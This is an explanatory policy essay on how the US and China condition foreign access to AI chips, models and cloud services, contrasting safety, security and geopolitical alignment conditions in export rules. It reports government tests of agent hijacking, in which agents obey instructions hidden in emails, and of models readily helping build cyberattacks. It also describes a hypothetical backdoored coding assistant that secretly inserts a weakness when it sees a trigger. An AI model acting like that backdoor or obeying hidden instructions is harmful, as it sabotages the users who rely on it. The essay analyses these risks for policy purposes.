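# Safety conditions and geopolitical alignment conditions in access to AI

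## Who controls access to advanced AI and on what terms

The most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the models that companies train there. Firms in the United States and China supply most of the chips and models, and their two governments can decide which foreigners may buy or use them. Governments with this kind of control usually attach conditions to access rather than simply granting or refusing it. They may want evidence that a system is not dangerous, that nobody can steal it or that the buyer has stopped dealing with a rival power. An *access regime* is the set of rules under which a state or coalition lets foreigners obtain AI chips, models, cloud services or complete AI systems.

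### The layers of supply

People in the industry usually describe AI supply as a stack, with the chip at the bottom. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks three parts of the chip: the logic wafers that do the calculating, the packaging that joins the pieces into one unit, and stacks of very fast memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging for the leading designers, such as Nvidia. Few factories can do this work, so a government can gain leverage over most of the world's supply through a handful of firms.

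The next layer is the data centre, a building full of such chips with the electricity and cooling to run them. By July 2026, companies had opened or were building more than 60 very large ones, which together had about 27% of the world's AI computing power (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Three of the top 60 are in China.

Models are the layer above data centres. A company can train a model without owning the data centre. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Most customers reach a closed model through a cloud service, which the provider can switch off. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and no government can recall the copies. Applications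 such as chatbots and coding tools are built on models and are the only layer most people use directly. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) reports that people use AI in nearly 150 countries.

The layers can also be in different countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these machines remotely. A company in Shanghai could train a model on American chips in Malaysia without bringing the chips into China.

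### Why two countries hold most of the computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of its chips are less powerful.

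AI computing power is distributed differently by ownership than by location. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the combined share controlled by the United States and China at about 90%. That is higher than the customs figures suggest, probably because American firms own data centres abroad. China is a distant second on all of these measures, so the phrase "two countries" overstates its part.

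The biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of the country's GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Teddy Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. This spending explains some of the American lead, but speed explains more, at least in the paper's financial model. The paper estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is worse than a doubling of its electricity price. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in the model because large projects there start running soonest, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth.

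Many American allies have very little AI computing power. The major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI data centres in operation.

China's weakness in AI is its supply of advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But China is strong elsewhere in the supply chain. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that China holds some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and Woodward and Rogoyski observe that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. Countries that cannot get American AI, or do not want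 it, can therefore turn to Chinese suppliers, which gives the United States a reason to demand that buyers drop them.

### How an export licence works

The main instrument of control is the export licence, a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing system. Before exporting chips, a company must check whether the regulations cover them, whether the destination requires a licence, who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with them. Any of these factors can make a licence necessary. If one is needed, the company applies, and officials refuse, approve, or approve with conditions.

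The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips based on their destination or their use. Chips now need a licence if they are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of *diversion*, which means passing controlled chips, or their computing power, to unauthorised users. Chips going anywhere in the world also need one if the seller knows they will end up in a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China).

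Since September 2026, US agencies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", because President Trump told them to in Executive Order 14434. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. An "SI semiconductor" in the November rule is therefore an AI chip.

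American rules also apply to chips after they have left the country. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers within a foreign country. For example, a firm in Kuala Lumpur that lawfully buys chips from California may need an American licence to ship them on to Jakarta or to transfer them to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, even if no American is involved.

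The November rule can require a licence even if no chips move. If a data centre bought its chips properly and later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator needs a licence from that point. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one, and those that continue without it face restrictions on future exports. Enforcement relies heavily on this threat, because American officials cannot easily inspect a data centre in Malaysia, but a data centre that wants more chips next year has a reason to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system.

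Woodward and Rogoyski trace how licensing expanded from hardware to the models themselves. The controls of October 2022 covered chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion framework added the parameters of the most advanced closed models and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, arms-embargoed countries got almost none, and all others faced caps on imported computing power. The Trump administration announced that May that it was ending the framework, whose main obligations had not yet taken effect. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to offer two of its models to any foreign person. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody.

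A government can also promote exports by lending to buyers, sending diplomats to make the case, or approving licences faster. Trump took this approach in a 2025 order on the "American AI technology stack" (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*), and his administration now promotes bundles of hardware, models and applications to foreign buyers. Promotion and restriction make each other more useful. If anyone could buy the best chips freely, offering them would give a government little leverage.

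### Clubs and nonaligned states

Governments can set their terms alone or together. A *club* here is a group of states that gives members benefits it withholds from outsiders, in return for meeting shared conditions. An AI club might offer chips with fewer licence requirements, investment in data centres, or early access to new models. In exchange, it might expect members to adopt the same export controls, protect their sites to a common standard, or exclude certain suppliers. The benefit must be hard for outsiders to get elsewhere, so advanced chips are suitable but open-weight models are not.

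The idea has a Cold War precedent in COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want a more constructive coalition, in which democracies would pool land, electricity, capital and supply chains, because they think no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. The US State Department already has an AI supply chain initiative called Pax Silica.

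A *nonaligned state* avoids exclusive commitment to the United States or China, whether or not it belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which was formed by states outside the Cold War blocs. Such a state might want to run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in its national data centre and use Huawei equipment in its telephone network. A state can be dependent without being nonaligned. Woodward and Rogoyski call every country except the United States and China a "dependent state", to varying degrees, including the American allies Britain and Japan.

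Allies worry about dependence too. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, though a longtime US ally, built its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as a warning that AI controls could lead even allies to build duplicates. The motive seems comparable, but most countries would find a leading AI model much harder to replace than GPS.

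### Three kinds of condition

A *safety condition* is a requirement meant to prevent harm from an AI system, and it applies in the same way to every supplier. A clear example is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, before a government allows its release. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5, and the strongest closed models completed the attack six or seven times in ten. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so these models' results do not show what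 the versions sold to customers would do.

A test like this only provides information until someone attaches a consequence to the result. A government would make it a safety condition by setting the same limit for every model, including those from its own country. The American models would be the first to exceed that limit, based on these raw scores.

A *security condition* is a requirement meant to prevent theft, diversion, sabotage or hostile use. For example, a government may allow chips to be exported on condition that the foreign data centre posts guards, keeps count of its chips and checks who its customers are. Smuggling is one reason for such conditions. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025. Even the low estimate is a serious amount, and the middle estimate of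 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Epoch AI used two methods, one based on allegations about chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on the trade among resellers inside China, and their results largely overlap.

An *alignment condition* requires a country or firm to take a political side. The usual example is a ban on Chinese suppliers. A ministry may get American chips, for instance, if it removes Huawei equipment from its data centres and promises not to buy more. "Alignment" here means geopolitical alignment, not the AI research sense of making AI systems follow human aims.

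Real conditions are harder to sort than these examples, which were chosen to be easy. A ban on Huawei equipment would be a security condition if the worry were that the equipment leaked data, and an alignment condition if the worry were that Huawei was Chinese and winning customers. The wording could be the same in both cases. The November rule's licence requirement for the five countries exempts chips going to companies headquartered in the United States that meet certain reporting requirements. This exemption may serve security, because American companies may be less likely to divert chips or easier to punish if they do, but it also favours American cloud companies over local ones.

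A buyer needs to know whether a condition concerns safety, security or geopolitical alignment, because it can meet the first by fixing the system and the second by securing the data centre, but must give up a partner to meet the third. Outsiders have an interest too, since countries that would never join an American bloc still have reason to support a club that keeps dangerous systems in check. When a government imposes all three conditions at once, can a buyer or an observer tell what the regime is for? Does its purpose matter if the systems are tested and the data centre is guarded either way?

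## How to tell a safety condition from an alignment condition

Governments seldom admit to imposing an alignment condition. Officials who ban a rival's technology usually call the ban a security measure, and they may well mean it. An outsider therefore learns more from how a rule works than from what its authors call it. Five questions help:

1. Does the rule regulate conduct or identity?
2. Could a Chinese supplier pass by changing its conduct?
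3. Would an equally risky American or allied system fail?
4. Has the government published its evidence, and can anyone get the decision reviewed?
5. Would a narrower rule deal with the same risk?

A rule may do badly on one of these tests and still have a good reason behind it, but if it does badly on all five, it is hard to explain as a safety measure.

### Applying the tests

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose *full-stack export packages* for it to promote abroad. Each package must cover hardware, data services, models, security and applications. Under the terms in the Federal Register (2026), the department will not approve a package with an open-weight model whose developer is based in a *country of concern* or controlled by owners from one. These countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela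 under Maduro.

The ban on Chinese open-weight models regulates identity. It is a *provenance rule*, meaning a rule that depends on nationality, ownership or place of headquarters. The term describes a rule's form and does not imply a purpose. Another requirement regulates applicants' conduct by making them describe how they will secure the software they supply and which cybersecurity standards they will meet.

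A Chinese developer could fix every flaw in its model and still fall under the ban. This matters because Chinese models don't all behave alike. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested several of them for "agent hijacking", in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. In September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on the Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. Less than a year later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the publicly known attacks testers tried had succeeded against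 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

The results show that a Chinese model can do well on a test that another Chinese model did badly on, though they don't show that any one developer improved, because the models came from different companies. GLM-5.2 did worse on misuse. It never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. GLM-5.2 might therefore meet a limit on hijacking but fail a limit on biological assistance, and Z.ai would know what to fix to meet either one.

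CAISI also points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China says the same of Z.ai's newest model, whose safeguards a user can remove with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". But the safeguards on an American open-weight model with the same skills would presumably be just as easy to remove, so this danger cannot justify treating the two differently. The export programme does not address the danger either. Commerce considers cybersecurity and other national security risks when it judges a package, but sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

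The published evidence is better than one might expect. CAISI describes its benchmarks and test settings, and outsiders can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests, though not the private ones. A second government helped assess Kimi K3, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The House report, however, has a classified annex. Secrecy can be necessary, since publishing a finding may reveal how spies obtained it, but a foreign buyer cannot weigh evidence it cannot see. Review is weak in the export programme, where Commerce promises to notify rejected consortia and lets them reapply but does not commit to giving reasons.

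The same programme contains a narrower rule for hardware. Applicants must disclose any Chinese products in the hardware part of a package but need not always remove them, although no Chinese firm may be a member or subcontractor of the consortium. Commerce may have chosen disclosure because it is hard to clear hardware supply chains of Chinese parts. Still, sabotage seems at least as easy to hide in a server as in a model whose parameters anyone can download.

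The tests need more care when applied to security conditions. A safety risk comes from how a system behaves, so the builder's nationality should matter little once testers have measured that behaviour. But a security risk often comes from an adversary's intentions, so a security condition can properly depend on identity, as when a data centre operator checks whether a customer belongs to a foreign army.

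### Why nationality might be a fair proxy for risk

A provenance rule cannot be a safety condition in the strict sense, because it does not apply to every supplier in the same way. It could still serve a safety purpose, and the best argument that it does starts from the risk of hidden backdoors.

A developer can plant a backdoor by training a model to behave normally until it meets a secret trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound software unless a certain defence ministry's name appeared in a project's files, in which case it would add a weakness that its developer knew how to exploit. Testers who did not know the trigger could run thousands of tests and see nothing wrong. Having the model's parameters would be of limited help, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way an engineer reads source code. CAISI's benchmarks for GLM-5.2 measure weaknesses that any attacker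 could use, and none of them tests for a planted trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". It adds that companies adapt and rename these models and build them into other products, which makes them hard to trace.

If inspectors cannot see the conduct that worries them, they have to judge by something visible. A developer whose government can order it to plant a backdoor is a worse risk than one that could refuse, even if their models get identical scores. Nationality would be a rough but reasonable measure of that hidden risk. Its accuracy depends on whether Chinese companies really have to obey such orders.

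### The dispute over China's National Intelligence Law

The usual evidence that they do is the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to require that help. Under Article 28, people who obstruct intelligence work risk up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law also places some limits on the agencies. They must respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations (Article 8), their staff must not exceed their powers (Article 19), and anyone may report abuses (Article 27).

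The China analyst Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, read the law broadly. An earlier counter-espionage law mainly required citizens to guard against foreign spies, whereas this one obliges them to help with China's own intelligence gathering. The law does not define "intelligence", give people an explicit right to refuse, or distinguish obstructing intelligence agencies from failing to help them.

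A narrower reading starts from Article 11, which says the agencies should collect information about acts that involve foreigners and endanger China's security and interests. On this reading, a company might have to help catch a foreign spy, but not to sabotage its own customers. The penalties fit this reading, since the law punishes obstruction but sets no separate penalty for declining to help. But Chinese law defines threats to security very loosely. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, notes that implementing rules for the counter-espionage law cover the spreading of "distorted" facts that could harm state security.

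The law's reach abroad is also in dispute. A May 2017 draft named "enterprises" among those with a duty to help, while the final text names only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner thinks the deletion softened the law, though he doubts it will help companies much. Carlsson thinks the drafters chose "organisations" because it is vaguer and leaves nobody out. She thinks the duty can extend to the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent company, but not to the foreign parent of a subsidiary in China.

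Huawei has disputed these questions for years. Its Beijing law firm, Zhong Lun, told the Financial Times that Chinese law does not compel the company to conduct "malicious activities". Wang Congwei, a lawyer at another Beijing firm, told the newspaper that Huawei could not refuse to cooperate. Huawei's publicity material in Poland cited a review by the law firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that the review contains a disclaimer that it is not a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies.

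Carlsson argues that Chinese companies find it hard to resist the authorities because of the party-state's power, and that this was already true before 2017. If she is right, neither a narrow reading of Article 7 nor its repeal should reassure a careful buyer.

American suppliers also have legal duties to their government. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel American technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. Tanner observes that American companies can contest intelligence demands in court and often have, while the Chinese law sets out no procedure for suspending an improper demand. This difference is important, but it may not reassure a foreign ministry that wants to keep its data from both governments.

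### Scrutiny or a ban

The natural reply is that all this shows a need for scrutiny, but a blanket ban requires further argument. The duty to assist matters most when a Chinese company runs the service, because the company then holds the customer's data and could pass it on. It matters less when a hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, because the developer then holds none of the hospital's data. CAISI ran its tests this way.

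A backdoor could still be in the model, but a buyer such as the hospital can limit the damage by cutting the model off from the internet, giving it no passwords and having someone check its output. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in the rules for international research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Academics have to check who their partners are, but few of the available tools consider what could go wrong with the particular technology. American agencies have started to help buyers assess such risks. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* describes advice from the National Security Agency and its partners on assessing the data, models, software and hardware in an AI system, including the risk of hidden backdoors.

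The US government has preferred narrower measures at home. In July 2026, officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases to discourage the use of Chinese models, according to an Axios report relayed by ChinaTechNews in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that there was still no general ban by mid-October. An American company could therefore run a Chinese open-weight model that the US government would not allow in its export packages. These policies do not necessarily conflict, because a government may tolerate a product without wanting to promote it. But allowing domestic use suggests that officials did not think the models were too dangerous for any use.

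More scrutiny will not help if inspectors cannot find a backdoor, and some uses are hard to isolate. A model that helps run a power grid, for example, needs access to the grid. For such uses, a ban based on provenance may be the narrowest rule that works. The case for a ban is much weaker for a homework tutor, so the backdoor argument supports bans limited to sensitive uses much better than bans on every use of a country's technology.

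### Five ways the two kinds blur

Officials with honest safety aims can still write rules that nobody can classify as safety or alignment conditions, most often because the rules use **nationality as a proxy for risk**. The export programme normally requires the company that owns a model to be at least 51% American-owned. For an open-weight model, it is enough if a qualifying American-owned company handles deployment, security and support. A French open-weight model could enter a package that way, but a Chinese one could not, even if the same company did the same work on it and found the same number of flaws.

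Governments also **bundle safety conditions with alignment conditions**. A consortium must cover all five layers of the package, and security is only one of them, so a company that excels at protecting AI systems must team up with suppliers that meet the programme's ownership rules before it can apply. Buyers have more freedom, since they may end up taking only some of the layers. Governments bundle test results too. The NIST announcement on DeepSeek reported the hijacking results alongside a finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as American models did. CAISI later published a "CCP alignment score" for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking alongside the model's results in mathematics and programming. Buyers may reasonably care whether a model repeats propaganda, but that is a different problem from whether it sends a user's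 passwords to a thief.

Sometimes the same word can describe either a safety condition or an alignment condition. A "trusted" supplier may be one that has passed an audit or one from a friendly country. "Dangerous" can be similarly ambiguous. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek test results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered three models from one Chinese company, but "foreign AI" would also include British and South Korean systems.

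When a decision rests on a single discretionary judgement, even people who know all the facts may not be able to tell the reasons for it. The US Commerce Department approves AI export packages that it finds to be in the national interest. It considers cybersecurity, export-control risks and the promotion of American AI, but it has no fixed scoring formula and may weigh these factors differently from case to case. If it rejects a package, an observer cannot tell whether the reason was poor security or a poor sales plan.

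The DeepSeek case shows how far such judgements can move from the original risk. A panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration then delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing, which did not reduce whatever risk the panel saw. A month later, Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* described new listings as almost certain and said their purpose was to protect investment in American models, which is a commercial aim.

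Finally, **exemptions go to friends**. In exceptional cases, Commerce may let a foreign company be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for its home country. These "National Champion Enterprises", as the Federal Register calls them, qualify if their participation advances the American national interest, and the bar on countries of concern still applies. The exemption for American companies in the November chip rule has a similar effect. Officials may know a friend's systems better and have good reason to worry less about them, but neither exemption depends on a safety test open to any company.

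### What exclusion and equal treatment reveal

An observer can reason about a government's motives from its behaviour. Suppose either safety or rivalry mainly drives a regime, and the observer initially thinks the two equally likely. The regime then excludes Chinese vendors. A government that cared about safety might well do this, say with probability 0.6, but one that cared about rivalry would almost certainly do it, say with probability 0.95. These figures and the ones below are illustrative, not estimates of any real government.

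Bayes' rule gives the observer's new belief that safety drives the regime:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30 / 0.775 ≈ 0.39

The exclusion has moved the observer only from 0.50 to 0.39, because both kinds of government would probably have done the same thing.

If an unsafe system from an allied country came up for approval, a government driven by safety would refuse it with probability 0.7, and one driven by rivalry with probability 0.1. The last two rows of the table are alternatives, and both start from 0.39.

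| What the regime does | Probability if driven by safety | Probability if driven by rivalry | Belief in safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes Chinese vendors | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Also refuses the unsafe allied system | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Admits the unsafe allied system | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

How a regime treats its friends is much better evidence of its motive than whether it excludes its rivals. A government driven by safety is seven times as likely to refuse a friend as one driven by rivalry, while a government driven by rivalry was only about 1.6 times as likely to exclude Chinese vendors as one driven by safety.

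The result does not depend much on the starting point. An observer who began with 0.8 confidence in the regime's good intentions would fall to about 0.72 after the exclusion, and to about 0.46 if the unsafe allied system were admitted. Someone who finds the backdoor argument convincing might think that a government driven by safety would exclude Chinese vendors with a probability of 0.9. Confidence then falls only to 0.49, so the exclusion is hardly evidence about the regime's intentions.

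Governments have mixed motives, and they may refuse an ally's system because of a trade dispute. They also rarely have to decide publicly on an unsafe allied system. The nearest case so far is the licence demand to Anthropic in June 2026, though that depended on the users' nationality. A government that wanted outsiders to believe in its safety aims could publish a limit now, without waiting for a better case, and hold its own companies' models to it.

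## What the American full-stack export packages require

President Trump started the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. Its stated aims, to extend American leadership in AI and to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", are geopolitical. It is less clear how much of the programme serves those aims, how much protects against theft or sabotage, and whether any of it concerns what the systems can do.

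### From the order to the menu

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme. Commerce asked for public comment that October, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that repeated the order's requirements for proposals. Each proposal must include a full stack, identify target countries or regional blocs, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help requested.

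The Department of Commerce accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and received 78 (Department of Commerce, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). On 16 November it named the first 33 packages (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026). Commerce set no cap on the number of packages, so some of the other 45 applications may still succeed.

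The 33 packages come from *pre-set consortia*, standing teams with a complete stack that American officials can offer foreign buyers from a "menu". The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* describes a second kind, the *on-demand consortium*, which companies form for a particular deal and which needs to cover only the layers involved. Applications for on-demand consortia opened on 30 November.

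A consortium whose package is on the menu gets help with selling it. Commerce may introduce the consortium to foreign officials, prioritise its licence applications and refer it to federal lenders, but guarantees none of this. The federal financing available is modest by the industry's standards. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculates that the two federal lenders most likely to be involved have about $305 billion to commit over six years, for projects of every kind. IFP expected the biggest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

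Faster licensing is probably worth more. *Promoting the Stack*, an early analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicted that the programme would appeal most to companies selling to countries where they need a licence. Three days after Commerce named the packages, the chip rule took effect, with licence requirements for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. A quicker licence review is now more useful in those markets than it was when the companies applied.

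### The rules for each layer

The Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which differ a good deal from layer to layer.

**Hardware** includes chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services. Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting American parts, assembly and related services. Commerce can still approve a package that falls short, but may ask for changes. This leniency is understandable, since TSMC makes the leading designers' chips mostly in Taiwan, and a data centre full of Nvidia processors could miss the threshold even if it contained no Chinese parts. The rule favours factories in Arizona over those in Taiwan, South Korea or Germany, so it looks more like industrial policy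 than a way of keeping China out.

**Models** face the strictest rules, including the 51% American ownership requirement and the ban on Chinese open-weight models. In the other layers, Commerce objects to companies in which a country of concern or its nationals hold a majority interest. For the owner of a model, it leaves out the word "majority", so a smaller Chinese stake might disqualify a developer.

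Commerce does not define when a model stops being Chinese, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a Chinese open-weight model that an American company has trained further. Salesforce, for example, will run the AI agents in its package on its own xGen models and on other companies' models. It would have to know whether each one was built from a Chinese model.

The other three layers are data pipelines, security and applications. Members that supply them need not be American but cannot come from a country of concern, so a Japanese cybersecurity company or a Kenyan data-labelling firm could take part. Only the lead company, the "anchor member", must be American and have no foreign parent.

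No member, subcontractor or local implementation partner in the package may have its headquarters in a country of concern or a majority owner from one. Local implementation partners are firms in the buyer's country that install the system, maintain it or train people to use it. The rule also excludes some firms based outside the countries of concern, such as a Malaysian software firm with a Chinese parent, or a Singaporean one whose founder owns most of the shares and holds a Chinese passport. Commerce may have trouble enforcing the rule, because applicants do not have to name most of their subcontractors and local partners.

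Commerce can make exceptions to the hardware and model rules for National Champion Enterprises, but only in packages for their home countries. Applicants must name the company and justify including it, and Commerce then consults the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. A French developer's closed model could therefore go into a package for France, but not into one for Senegal. This limit makes more sense as a concession to governments that want their own companies involved than as a quality or security measure, since it would be odd to consider the same model good enough for France but not for Senegal. It also stops those companies from using American support to compete in third countries.

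### Why Chinese hardware can stay

The law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) calls the exclusion of Chinese technology "near total". The exception is Chinese hardware, which is allowed if it is disclosed. Chinese suppliers still cannot be subcontractors, and Commerce does not explain how it distinguishes subcontracting from selling equipment.

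The exception is hard to explain if the rules are mainly meant to prevent sabotage, which is no harder to hide in a server than in a model. It would make more sense if the aim were to win customers from Chinese companies. The rules would then be strictest about models and applications, where Chinese companies compete for those customers directly, and looser about parts such as power supplies, which hardly any customers consider when choosing a data centre.

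But the difficulty of clearing Chinese parts from hardware supply chains would explain the exception just as well. Disclosure also lets Commerce reject a package after seeing what is in it. So the exception is only weak evidence of a commercial or geopolitical motive. It is better evidence that Commerce could have written a narrower rule for models, such as asking applicants to disclose a Chinese model, say what it was for and explain how they would contain it.

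### How Commerce decides

A package that meets these rules goes to a national-interest decision, in which Commerce considers:

1. compliance with the programme's requirements;
2. the potential to advance the goals of Executive Order 14320;
3. national security, including export controls, end uses, end users, cybersecurity and "other risk-mitigation considerations";
4. cybersecurity design and standards.

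The first includes all the nationality and ownership rules, the second adds the aim of reducing dependence on adversaries, and the third and fourth are about security.

Commerce can weigh the four as it sees fit, but a proposal will generally have a stronger case if it identifies a market with real demand where American help could sway a buyer who is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Part of the reasoning is that public money should go where it makes the most difference. If, to use invented numbers, federal support raised the chance of an American sale from 90% to 95% in South Korea and from 30% to 50% in Indonesia, it would produce one extra sale for every twenty attempts in South Korea and one for every five in Indonesia.

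But that argument applies equally to any competitor. Taking a Moroccan contract from a French supplier would benefit American exporters just as taking one from Huawei would. Commerce asks applicants to describe all relevant foreign competition, but it singles out only competition from countries of concern as strengthening the case. Nor does it ask whether the rival product is dangerous, so a package that displaced a well-tested Chinese system would get the same credit as one that displaced a dangerous one. This preference is the hardest part of the call to explain as a security measure, although Commerce can still approve a package for any foreign market.

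### No test of what the models can do

The call does not require anyone to evaluate the models in a package for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a power company. It also does not require human oversight, such as having a person approve an AI agent's actions before it takes them. Yet the applications that Commerce suggests for the packages include healthcare, law, transport and defence.

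The standards it names are for protecting computer systems. One is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk. The other is NIST Special Publication 800-53B, which sets baseline security controls for federal information systems, with stricter baselines for systems whose failure would do more harm. Applicants can instead use a comparable framework that suits the target market. Neither NIST document is a test of a model's outputs, so a consortium could follow either one fully and still sell a model that explains how to culture a pathogen.

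Commerce could perhaps consider such a model under "other risk-mitigation considerations", but no one has set a limit that a developer could design to or a buyer could rely on. These points apply only to the pre-set packages, because Commerce left the terms for on-demand consortia to later notices and guidance.

A defender of the programme could reasonably reply that an export office is the wrong place for safety tests. A model too dangerous to sell abroad with federal help is probably too dangerous to sell in the United States without it, and the government should deal with it before anyone buys it. But Commerce describes the packages on the menu as "vetted", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick marked the November announcement by calling the United States the leader in "trusted" AI. A health ministry could easily take those words to mean that somebody had checked how the models behave.

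Before Commerce wrote the call, IFP had proposed a partial remedy, which was to include a "sovereign evaluations toolkit" in the packages, developed with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The toolkit would combine testing software with hardware to host the model. A buyer could use it to check for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, see how easily users can talk the model out of its safeguards, and test compliance with local law. For closed models, the toolkit would use *confidential computing*, in which the hardware protects data while processing it. The buyer could then test the model on its own premises without seeing the trained parameters, and confirm that the version it tested was the one in use.

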